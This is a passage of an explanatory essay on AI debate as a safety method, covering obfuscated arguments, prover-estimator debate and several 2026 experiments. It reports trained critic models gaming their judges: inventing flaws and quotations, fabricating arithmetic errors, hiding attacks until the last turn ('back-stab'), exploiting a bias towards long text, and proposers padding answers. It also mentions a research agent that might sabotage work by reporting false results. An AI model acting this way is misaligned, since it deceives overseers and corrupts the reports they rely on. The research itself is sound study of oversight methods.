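Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors other than itself. The debater picks some number *X* and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest critic doesn't know which one to attack. A critic who could reliably tell, each time the debater split the range again, could factor the number. The critic can only argue that there must be a mistake somewhere, because the number fails a primality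 test. The dishonest debater can then reply that the proof that the test works must contain a mistake.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble. The proof that the test works is short, and a judge might see that finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If the critic finds no mistake, that is good evidence that there isn't one. Judges had no such clue with the physics arguments, because as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct dishonest arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they had been studying.

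In their method, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those arguments in the same way.

In formal logic, a debater can split a false answer into many claims of which exactly one is false. Let *F* be the false answer and *A* a statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater claims "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Because *F* is false, the first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true. To defend "*A*", the debater introduces another such statement, *B*, and claims "if *B*, then *A*" and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A*". Both are true if *A* is true, and exactly one is false if *A* is false, depending on *B*. The debater splits "if *A*, then *F*" in the same way.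 Each round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024. A critic who can't tell whether *A*, *B* and the other added statements are true has no reason to suspect the false claim more than any other.

Such arguments can't be told from honest ones by their length or by their need for every claim to be right, because Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments had the same features. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The largest disagreement at the endpoints was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. A debater's argument can also differ from the reasoning that led to its belief without being suspect, since an honest expert may know the answer through intuition and still have to build a long argument for a judge who doesn't share that intuition.

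Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that people can construct such arguments. They had written a number of them, reviewed them, and concluded that a debater could get good at writing them with practice. An expert might notice that something was off, for instance because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces, but might be unable to justify the suspicion to the judge. The benefit to the dishonest side was also less clear in free-form debates, where it had plenty of easier tricks. The debates are therefore decent evidence that the problem exists, but they reveal little about how common it is.

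### Fifty checks of a thousand steps

Suppose a proposer's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right, and one is wrong. The critic can check 50 steps and has no idea where to look, so it finds the error 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the judge sees 50 correct steps, just as it would if the whole argument were correct. A judge who began with a 50% suspicion that the argument contained an error should now put the probability at

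0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 48.7%

Fifty clean checks give the judge almost no evidence that the argument is sound. To find the error 95% of the time, the critic would have to check 950 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that with that much effort, one could drop the debate, have both sides write out their arguments in full, and use an AI to check every step.

Length alone doesn't defeat an honest critic. If the conclusion were wrong only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 50 random checks would expose an error in more than 99% of false arguments.

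Repeating the debate helps if the argument isn't too long. If a critic can check 50 steps of a 1,000-step argument that has one false step, it finds the error one time in 20, which still gives the model something to learn from in training. With a million steps and the same 50 checks, it finds the error one time in 20,000. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may work for arguments too large for an unaided person to understand, but that those arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation available for training.

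This is much less than the theory had suggested. Cross-examination extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose supporting arguments are exponentially long, provided that the debaters had unlimited computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think we can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a debater can write out a complete proof for a randomised checker to verify. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to reduce the computation an honest debater needs, has much the same limit because the debaters must write out the full argument.

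### Each rule favours one side

The judge needs a rule for when the critic says there is an error somewhere but can't find it. If this counts as a refutation, an honest critic can defeat the false 1,000-step argument, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct 1,000-step argument and will also win. If the critic has to point to the error, correct arguments are safe, but false ones survive 95% of the time.

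The table shows the result when the critic always objects, with Youden's *J* in the last column.

| What the judge does if the critic finds no error | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the argument | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Accepts the argument | 95% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Tosses a coin | 47.5% | 50% | 0.025 |

Changing the rule turns one kind of mistake into the other. It can't push *J* above 0.05, because the judge has no more information than before. Whoever writes the rules therefore decides whether such debates favour the attacker or the defender. (Critics who learn to make false objections in training are a further problem, because they can exploit any rule that lets an unproved objection win.)

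The judge could do better with a reason to think this critic would have found any error, as with the short proof of the primality test. Barnes and Christiano list three ways this can fail. The critic might have missed an error. Even if it would have found any error, the honest proposer may not know that. Or the proposer may know it only from long experience with similar problems, which it can't pass on to the judge in a debate.

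### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed that the critic estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, instead of having to find the error. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the idea for a wider audience, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the full mathematics. Three further authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, so this description follows the July 2026 version.

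The proposer becomes the prover and the critic becomes the estimator. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims whose truth would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The rules compare the probability that these numbers imply for the claim with the estimator's earlier probability for it. If the two differ, the prover gains if it correctly said whether the earlier number was too high or too low, and loses if it got the direction wrong.
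5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the judge rules on the small claim that is left. The prover gains if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover predicted.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow each round so that an honest prover who catches the estimator late in the debate can recover all its earlier losses.

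Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true, and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with its view that the main claim is false, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. If the prover then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, the judge will find the subclaim true nine times out of ten. The prover gains 0.1 each time the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so its average gain is zero. Saying that 90% is too high does no better. The estimator can therefore withstand a false argument without knowing where the error is.

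Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works against any dishonest prover. For every strategy the prover might use, some estimator gives probabilities that the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth well enough to profit. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 8^*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That term is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round has to split a claim into only a few subclaims.

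The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it builds one using the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find one some other way. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each question, and it assumes that the two sides know the same things. When the commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to be the same model or similar ones. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't handle.

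### The honest arguments that still lose

Stopping false arguments is easy if true ones may lose too. For an honest prover to win, it must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, however the errors are related. A low *ρ* means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

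If a claim counts as true when most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to change the result. For the conclusion to be certainly wrong, each of the 66 would need about a 26% chance of being wrong, which makes *ρ* about 4. In the 1,000-step argument, a 0.1% chance per step is enough, so *ρ* is 1,000. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because each split has a *ρ* of 2 and it takes ten splits to reach a single step, so the factors multiply to 1,024.

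Suppose an honest prover offers a correct 1,000-step argument. A dishonest estimator says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 percentage points off on each step, so it loses almost nothing when the judge rules on a single step. An honest estimator would give exactly the same numbers for a 1,000-step argument that really did have a hidden error. The protocol can't tell the two cases apart, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to have the prover lose both. Their rule therefore favours the attacker when the argument is fragile and protects the defender only when it is robust.

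Even with stable arguments, the reward for honesty may be small. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the argument and the stake in the final round is 1. For *ρ* = 4 and a depth of three, that minimum is 1/256. If each split instead had 99 subclaims that all had to be true, the minimum would be about 1/96,000,000, far too small to affect training.

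Ordinary mathematical proofs are among the arguments that lose, as is any other reasoning in which every step matters, because one bad step ruins the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, which a computer can check, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For a large piece of software, the prover could supply enough tests that no single one is decisive.

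Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable version of an argument exists whenever its most basic claims have enough independent evidence. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. They leave open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could reliably tell if all three might be wrong for the same reason.

### Barnes's objection

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. It was already accepted that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the problem was to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading.

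Irving agreed with her first comment, that the paper shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for such methods. He added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, so few people had studied it in detail. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, was less sure. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that only honest arguments were at risk, and that the result should matter a good deal to them.

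Barnes seems right about the original examples. The honest arguments in them were long and depended on many claims all being true, which the stability condition rules out. But she acknowledged that the honest debaters in her physics debates may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. If so, the protocol loses less than the examples suggest. Nobody in the exchange had data on how often an honest debater can find a stable argument.

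Pfau proposed a debate in which the debaters would see a textbook's proof of theorem *X* and the judge, without seeing it, would have to decide whether it uses theorem *Y*. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

### A limit on what new rules can do

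*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the stability condition isn't just a weakness of one protocol. In the paper's own, simpler protocol, the proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic then shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

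Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the critic picks one of the 66. If the conclusion that most of the 99 papers support the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so the critic has about a one in four chance of picking one of those. If the proposer instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn the majority. The critic wins by pointing this out, even if all 50 papers are sound.

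Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each question, not just on average. Honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the critic doesn't have to know which subclaim is false. But the chance of catching a false claim shrinks with each round, to about 1 in 64 after three rounds with *ρ* = 4, so the debate has to run many times. That is still far less work than checking all of the roughly 970,000 endpoints of an argument that splits into 99 parts, each of which splits the same way twice more.

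Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can obtain a judgement but can't examine how the person reached it. For the 1,000-step argument, their bound implies that a judge needs at least 900 checks to be right 95% of the time, both when the argument contains an error and when it doesn't.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the critic can find the error only by asking. A critic who knows the subject may have a good idea of where to look, and then needs far fewer checks. Barnes still hopes for a protocol that can tell when the debaters have this kind of understanding, so that their failure to find a flaw would count as evidence that the argument is sound. Judges could then accept some long honest arguments that aren't stable, but nobody has such a protocol yet.

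Removing the second debater doesn't avoid the difficulty either. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) let a single AI prove its answer to a verifier. According to Li and colleagues, this method works only if the answer stays the same when a small share of the judgements behind it are wrong, which is a form of stability, or if the judgements have a special algebraic structure.

### What the safety case takes for granted

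A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show to make such a case for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to keep the agent's error rate low, in a setting where a few errors can't do much damage.

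One of the key assumptions in the safety case sketch is that obfuscated arguments don't win. To support it, the researchers rely on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time and which they believed would avoid the problem. They say the finished safety case should contain a proof. They also need stability, but they had no evidence for it and left that box in their diagram blank.

They argue that instability makes the protocol less useful, not less safe, because the protocol gives no answer to an unstable question. This is reasonable if people can do without the answer, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol won't be very useful if many of the relevant questions are unstable. Research decisions could be a hard case, because some depend on taste that a researcher or a model has picked up from many examples and can't turn into a step-by-step argument.

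Prover-estimator debate also lacks the protection of cross-examination. A prover can define a term differently from one subclaim to the next, as the debater did with the iceberg, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim may not notice. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two methods, but they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case along these lines.

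## The case that the critic wins whether or not it is right

A critic that can't find an error can still claim to have found one. An honest critic that checked 50 steps of a long argument and found them all sound would say so. But if the critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer, as in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, it gets nothing for saying so. If it instead invents a flaw that fools the judge one time in twenty, it gets 5% of the full reward on average. An invented flaw that fails leaves the critic no worse off than conceding, so a critic that learns from reward should end up objecting to everything.

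The critic's edge comes from how the judge decides, not from refusing to concede, since a proposer with a wrong answer has no reason to concede either. The optimistic case for debate needs a judge who rejects an answer as soon as the critic exposes one flaw. If the judge can't tell real flaws from invented ones, a critic can win under the same rule by inventing them. Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of believing each false objection, independently of the others, and rejects the answer if any is believed. Against a correct answer, a critic who makes one false objection wins 10% of the time, one who makes three wins 27% of the time, and one who makes ten wins 65% of the time. Objections also often take less work to make than to answer, which is why stalling works.

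Kenton and colleagues saw this incentive override their instructions. In one prompt they told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered, and in another to present the strongest case against the solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. Sometimes it pointed to steps the proposer had skipped. At other times it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. These quibbles occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long text. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict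 the players, as their word limits did.

### The last word

In many debates the critic also speaks last, so the proposer can't answer its final objection. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, describes a troubling version of this problem, in which each argument seems decisive until the next one. Demski uses the word "defeater" for an argument that convinces the judge that the previous one fails. In the essay's example, one AI advises someone who has found $100 to buy a kitten. The other objects that this person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would adopt the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts.

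Such an exchange would end with a good argument if defeaters existed only for bad ones, but a clever enough debater might find a convincing defeater for a good argument too. A debater with nothing honest left to say would then do better to bluff than to concede, because conceding means certain defeat while bluffing keeps the debate going. The winner would be whoever happened to be speaking when the debate stopped.

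Demski proposed a scoring rule to discourage bluffing. The judge assesses each turn as it comes. A debater gains 1 point for an argument that seems to refute the opponent's decisively, and loses 2 if the opponent then refutes it. A debater who concedes loses no further points. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the debate stops after each turn, and that the opponent refutes every bluff it gets to answer. If the penalty were only 1 point, a bluff would gain 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. With a penalty of 2, it loses 0.6 on average, so conceding is better.

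Rohin Shah, who later worked on the 2026 DeepMind experiment, replied in the comments that no scoring rule, including Demski's, can make honesty the only stable way to play if every argument has a convincing defeater. The players then can't tell honest arguments from dishonest ones by how they fare in the game. Under Demski's rule, the first speaker could lie and the second might not object, because it could lose 2 points if the first answered a truthful objection with another lie.

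Shah was more hopeful about the case in which some honest arguments have no convincing defeater. If the debate is long enough to reach one of these, the honest debater makes the last convincing argument, so a dishonest debater doesn't necessarily win by refusing to give up. Demski accepted that the scoring rule helped only under odd assumptions that made debate look doomed anyway, but still suspected that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a false defeater for any claim. Demski hoped that such defeaters would at least be harder to find than honest ones.

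A scoring rule that makes one debater's loss exactly the other's gain removes any incentive to concede, but it also removes any reason to keep quiet about a real flaw. In an argument that Demski quotes, Vojtěch Kovařík, co-author of the model of short debates, imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but might also confuse the judge. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the debater may not mention the flaw.

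Shah seems right that the last word matters less when false objections eventually run out, but most experimental debates end long before that. If the proposer can't reply, the critic only has to fool the judge once with a false objection. A critic that speaks again after the rebuttal can save its objection for the end. This advantage comes from the order of speaking, though, and a designer can give the proposer the final turn, as Kenton's team did in their longer version.

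### Critics that invented flaws without being paid to win

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI encountered false objections well before anyone trained critics this way. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), they trained a model to imitate people's criticisms of summaries. When asked for a critique, the model had to give one even if the summary was perfect, though it separately scored whether the summary had any flaws. People who saw eight of its critiques found fault with 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. They also rated the summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6. They may have noticed more real flaws, or the critiques may have convinced them of false ones.

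Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-find flaw and then judge other reviewers' critiques of them. Reviewers with a model's help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the others. Because assisted reviewers made more critiques, they must also have made more invalid ones, but the share hardly changed. The check covered only summaries that really were flawed, so we learn little from it about how the critic affects people's view of a sound answer. The researchers warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

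A later experiment on computer code shows the trade-off between catching errors and inventing them more clearly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and to rate critiques of that code. The researchers used the ratings to train a critic, CriticGPT. It caught more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per example. It also raised many more trivial complaints and imaginary bugs than the reviewers did, though fewer than ChatGPT did.

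Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this tradeoff by generating many critiques and choosing among them with a quality score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more real problems but made more false claims. They didn't know which bonus size would be best for training. Contractors who edited the critic's output made fewer false claims than the critic alone, largely because they could delete its bad comments.

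CriticGPT invented bugs even though it was not rewarded for getting code rejected and the contractors were told to favour critiques that were accurate and avoided trivial complaints. A debate critic rewarded only for rejections lacks these restraints, so it will probably raise many more false objections for each extra error it catches.

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts doesn't ensure that its criticisms are right. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to score mathematical proofs as experts would. When a proof was flawed, the model could earn full reward by giving the right score, even if the flaws it described didn't exist. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real.

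False objections do less harm when the reader can check and discard them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an OpenAI model now reviews every code change within the company, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. A developer can test the code before acting on a comment, but a weak judge in a training run has to decide from the text alone.

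### Training a critic to win

In 2026, Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau trained models to debate competition mathematics, and the critic learned to make false objections. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. In the main runs the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, and in a second set of runs Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the judge.

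Wells and colleagues tried two forms of debate. In the two-turn form, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded. The four-turn form added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic, so the critic had the last word in both forms. The debaters reasoned privately before their first turns. No piece of writing could exceed 768 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

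For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the answer key. They expected the first to do worst and the second to do best. Each training step used 64 problems with eight debates per problem, and 100 steps of the four-turn form cost about $250. The researchers ran each reported comparison only once, with a single random seed.

The proposer became more accurate on unseen problems in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate fell between the two comparisons, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen judge, the methods differed little, probably because this judge could classify the solutions almost perfectly from the start.

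The judge's verdicts got worse even as the answers improved. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. With the Qwen judge, which was as capable as the debaters, false rejections also increased, but more slowly and by a smaller amount.

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. A typical complaint was that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof", though MATH problems ask for a final answer. In the four-turn form, the critic also learned to hide its attack until its final turn. It first wrote that the solution appeared correct, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and then called it incorrect. The researchers call this the "back-stab" strategy,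 and it seemed to sway the Llama judge reliably.

The researchers blame the rules of the debate. The critic gained only if the judge rejected the claim, had no incentive to be honest and spoke last. They expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks under the same rules. Penalising false objections or making closing statements simultaneous might stop this particular trick, but they aren't sure whether such fixes would keep working or just lead the critic to subtler tricks.

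The experiment is weaker evidence about how much debate helps the proposer. Wells and colleagues had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. The debaters' prompts also included a note about seeking the truth, whose effect the researchers hadn't tested. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, which they think led Wells's team to weaken it with the 768-token limit. That limit may also have helped the critic, since a correct solution shortened to fit is easier to call incomplete.

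Even so, a critic learned to bluff in a separate experiment with different models. When Kenton and colleagues turned off their judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic in the two-turn version invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. It put its claims in bold and capital letters and easily swayed the judge.

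### Why the proposer still improved

Wells and colleagues suggest that a proposer who expects to lose still does best by giving the best solution it can. Suppose a harsh judge, after hearing the critic, accepts only 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the proposer tries a problem eight times and gets it right four times, the judge accepts an average of 1.2 of the four correct answers and 0.2 of the four wrong ones.

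The average reward is then 0.175 per attempt. A correct answer earns 0.30, which is 0.125 above the average, and a wrong one earns 0.05, which is 0.125 below it. Wells and colleagues trained their debaters on how far each reward was above or below the average for the same problem. Correct answers therefore become more likely, even though the critic wins more than 80% of the debates. With a perfect judge, a correct answer would be 0.5 above the average, so training with the harsh judge favours correct answers a quarter as strongly.

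The comparison with two other imaginary judges shows that harshness by itself makes no difference. The last column gives the chance that all eight attempts get the same verdict, in which case the proposer learns nothing from that problem.

| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Youden's *J* | Nothing learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 30% | 5% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Lenient | 95% | 70% | 0.25 | 20% |
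| Rejects nearly everything | 3% | 0.5% | 0.025 | 87% |

The harsh judge nearly always sides with the critic and the lenient judge usually sides with the proposer, but they are equally useful for training. Like the harsh judge, the third judge is six times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, but it accepts so few answers that it provides little to learn from. A critic that keeps getting better at winning can make a harsh judge more like the third.

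*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that fits the prediction by Rad and colleagues that a positive *J* is enough for learning. The researchers trained a model with random errors added to its reward and measured its best score on unit tests, which check whether code works. With 5% of wrong answers accepted, rejecting 50% of correct answers instead of 5% made almost no difference (the best scores were 0.896 and 0.892). With 50% of wrong answers accepted, the same change, which reduced *J* to 0, lowered the best score from 0.878 to 0.781.

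This probably explains much of what happened in the mathematics debates, but other causes may have contributed. The proposer improved even without a critic, and some of the gains could have come from learning to finish a solution within 768 tokens.

### Whether a dishonest critic is tolerable

Wells and colleagues suggest that developers who plan to use only the proposer after training might not care what the critic said during it. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence for this. They told the critic to lead their weakened judge to the wrong verdict. At first the critic was vague and often missed obvious errors. Later in training, it made up arithmetic errors and the judge believed them, which made the verdicts worse. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

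But a critic's false objections are systematic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, points out that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a judge's systematic errors, but not random ones. If the critic most often objects that solutions are incomplete, the proposer has an incentive to write solutions that look complete. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of long correct solutions, 10% of short correct ones and 15% of long wrong ones. A long wrong solution then earns more reward on average than a short correct one. The proposer may learn to pad its solutions before it learns to get more answers right, and on problems where it can produce only short correct solutions or long wrong ones, it will learn to produce the long wrong ones.

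*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) is also less reassuring than the simple model. It finds that when a system learns through debate, errors in the judge's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately, and that debaters who oppose each other can be less useful for learning than debaters who cooperate. Rewarding the critic only for rejections may therefore be a mistake even before it learns to lie.

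A dishonest critic is harder to accept if people will rely on it after training. Doubly-efficient debate, for instance, depends on the critic sometimes staying silent, which a critic that objects to everything never does.

Training the critic to bluff also poses a risk to the proposer, because in Kenton's experiment the same model writes the answers and criticises them. In the longer debates with the weakened judge, the proposer's rebuttals came to rely on bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues say these habits weren't what they had hoped for, and they leave the broader link between debate training and deception to future work.

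Developers could avoid the problem if a critic didn't need training. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this without training any model. For each of 28 questions, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated training by favouring the solutions that scored best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Favouring the critiques that lowered the proposer's score most, as training would, made no detectable difference. If that holds in real training, a critic that follows a fixed prompt might do as well as one that learns to win, without the same pressure to deceive the judge.

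Kenton and colleagues found the opposite. A proposer they trained against fixed critics did no better than one trained without a critic, and they concluded that the critic had to learn too. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its questions may have been too easy, or its simulated training too mild, for a better critic to matter. Kenton's result deserves more weight for now because it comes from actual training, although those runs were preliminary.

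## The case that the judge's own checking matters more than the side

A false objection wins only if the judge believes it. The critic that invented quotations in Kenton's experiment would have lost to a judge who looked for them in the solution. This suggests that neither attacking nor defending has a lasting advantage, and that the result depends on the critic's skill and how carefully the judge checks. On this view, a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tests its objections instead of trusting them as expert testimony.

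The main evidence comes from experiments that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026. It supports the first condition fairly well. The second is harder to establish, because a judge could also do well by copying a critic who is usually right.

### Five pairs of models

In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer judged. Three pairings worked on 976 programming contest problems from CodeContests+, and two on the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The gap in ability was largest for the Gemini models, where the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%. Judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic couldn't help by revealing hidden evidence, as debaters could in the experiments with science fiction stories.

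Each judge gave verdicts in four formats:

- **Answer only:** the judge sees the problem and the proposer's answer.
- **Consultancy:** the proposer also defends its answer in two speeches.
- **Critic's opening:** the judge sees the answer and the critic's decision to agree or disagree, usually with reasons.
- **Full debate:** after the critic's opening, both sides give two speeches, writing each round at the same time.

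The table shows the judges' macro-F1 in each format. The last column gives the critic's macro-F1 for its decisions to agree or disagree, calculated from the published counts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate | Critic itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
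| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 15.7 and 14.0 points in the first three pairings. In the last two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points. The critic was much better than the unaided judge in the first three pairings, but no better in the last two.

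For the larger Qwen pairing, debate's gain over consultancy depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example independently. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while the debate score barely moved. This reduced the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure.

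Extra text doesn't explain the gains either. In preliminary runs with the two Qwen pairings, the researchers added a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own answer. The larger judge's score didn't clearly change, and the smaller judge's fell by 5.6 points.

### Which mistakes the critic prevented

In the three pairings that gained, replacing consultancy with debate cut false acceptances by between 7.3 and 10.0 percentage points of all verdicts, and false rejections by less than 2 points. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell from roughly 49% to 22% for the Gemini judge, from 70% to 47% for the Opus judge and from 61% to 33% for the Qwen judge. In the same order, Youden's *J* rose from about 0.50 to 0.78, from 0.26 to 0.52 and from 0.34 to 0.62.

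Adding a critic didn't make judges reject more correct answers, as it would have if they simply believed whoever attacked. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it often rejected correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. The critic helped mostly by agreeing with the proposer. After the critic's opening, Opus 4.5 accepted 33.3 percentage points more of the correct answers and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

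This is good evidence against a general advantage for the attacker, but it doesn't show that judges can resist a hostile critic. The critics were free to agree, and they seldom objected to correct answers, doing so in 0.8% and 1.7% of the puzzle debates and in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates. Elasky and colleagues think false objections are easier to make about code because a wrong account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge who isn't running it. In one debate, the critic left out a line that updates a counter, concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3, and repeated its account after the proposer pointed out the missing line.

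The code judges' original instructions also favoured the proposer. Judges could reject a program only if they had a specific input on which it failed, and were told to lean towards accepting it when in doubt. These rules may partly explain the low rate of false rejections.

In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks, judges who saw debates accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong by the collection's tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers blame the tests. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepts only nine. The researchers had AI models review all 1,140 tasks, and the models found problems in 646. If the researchers are right, many of the answers that judges accepted were correct despite being marked wrong.

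### Checking and summarising

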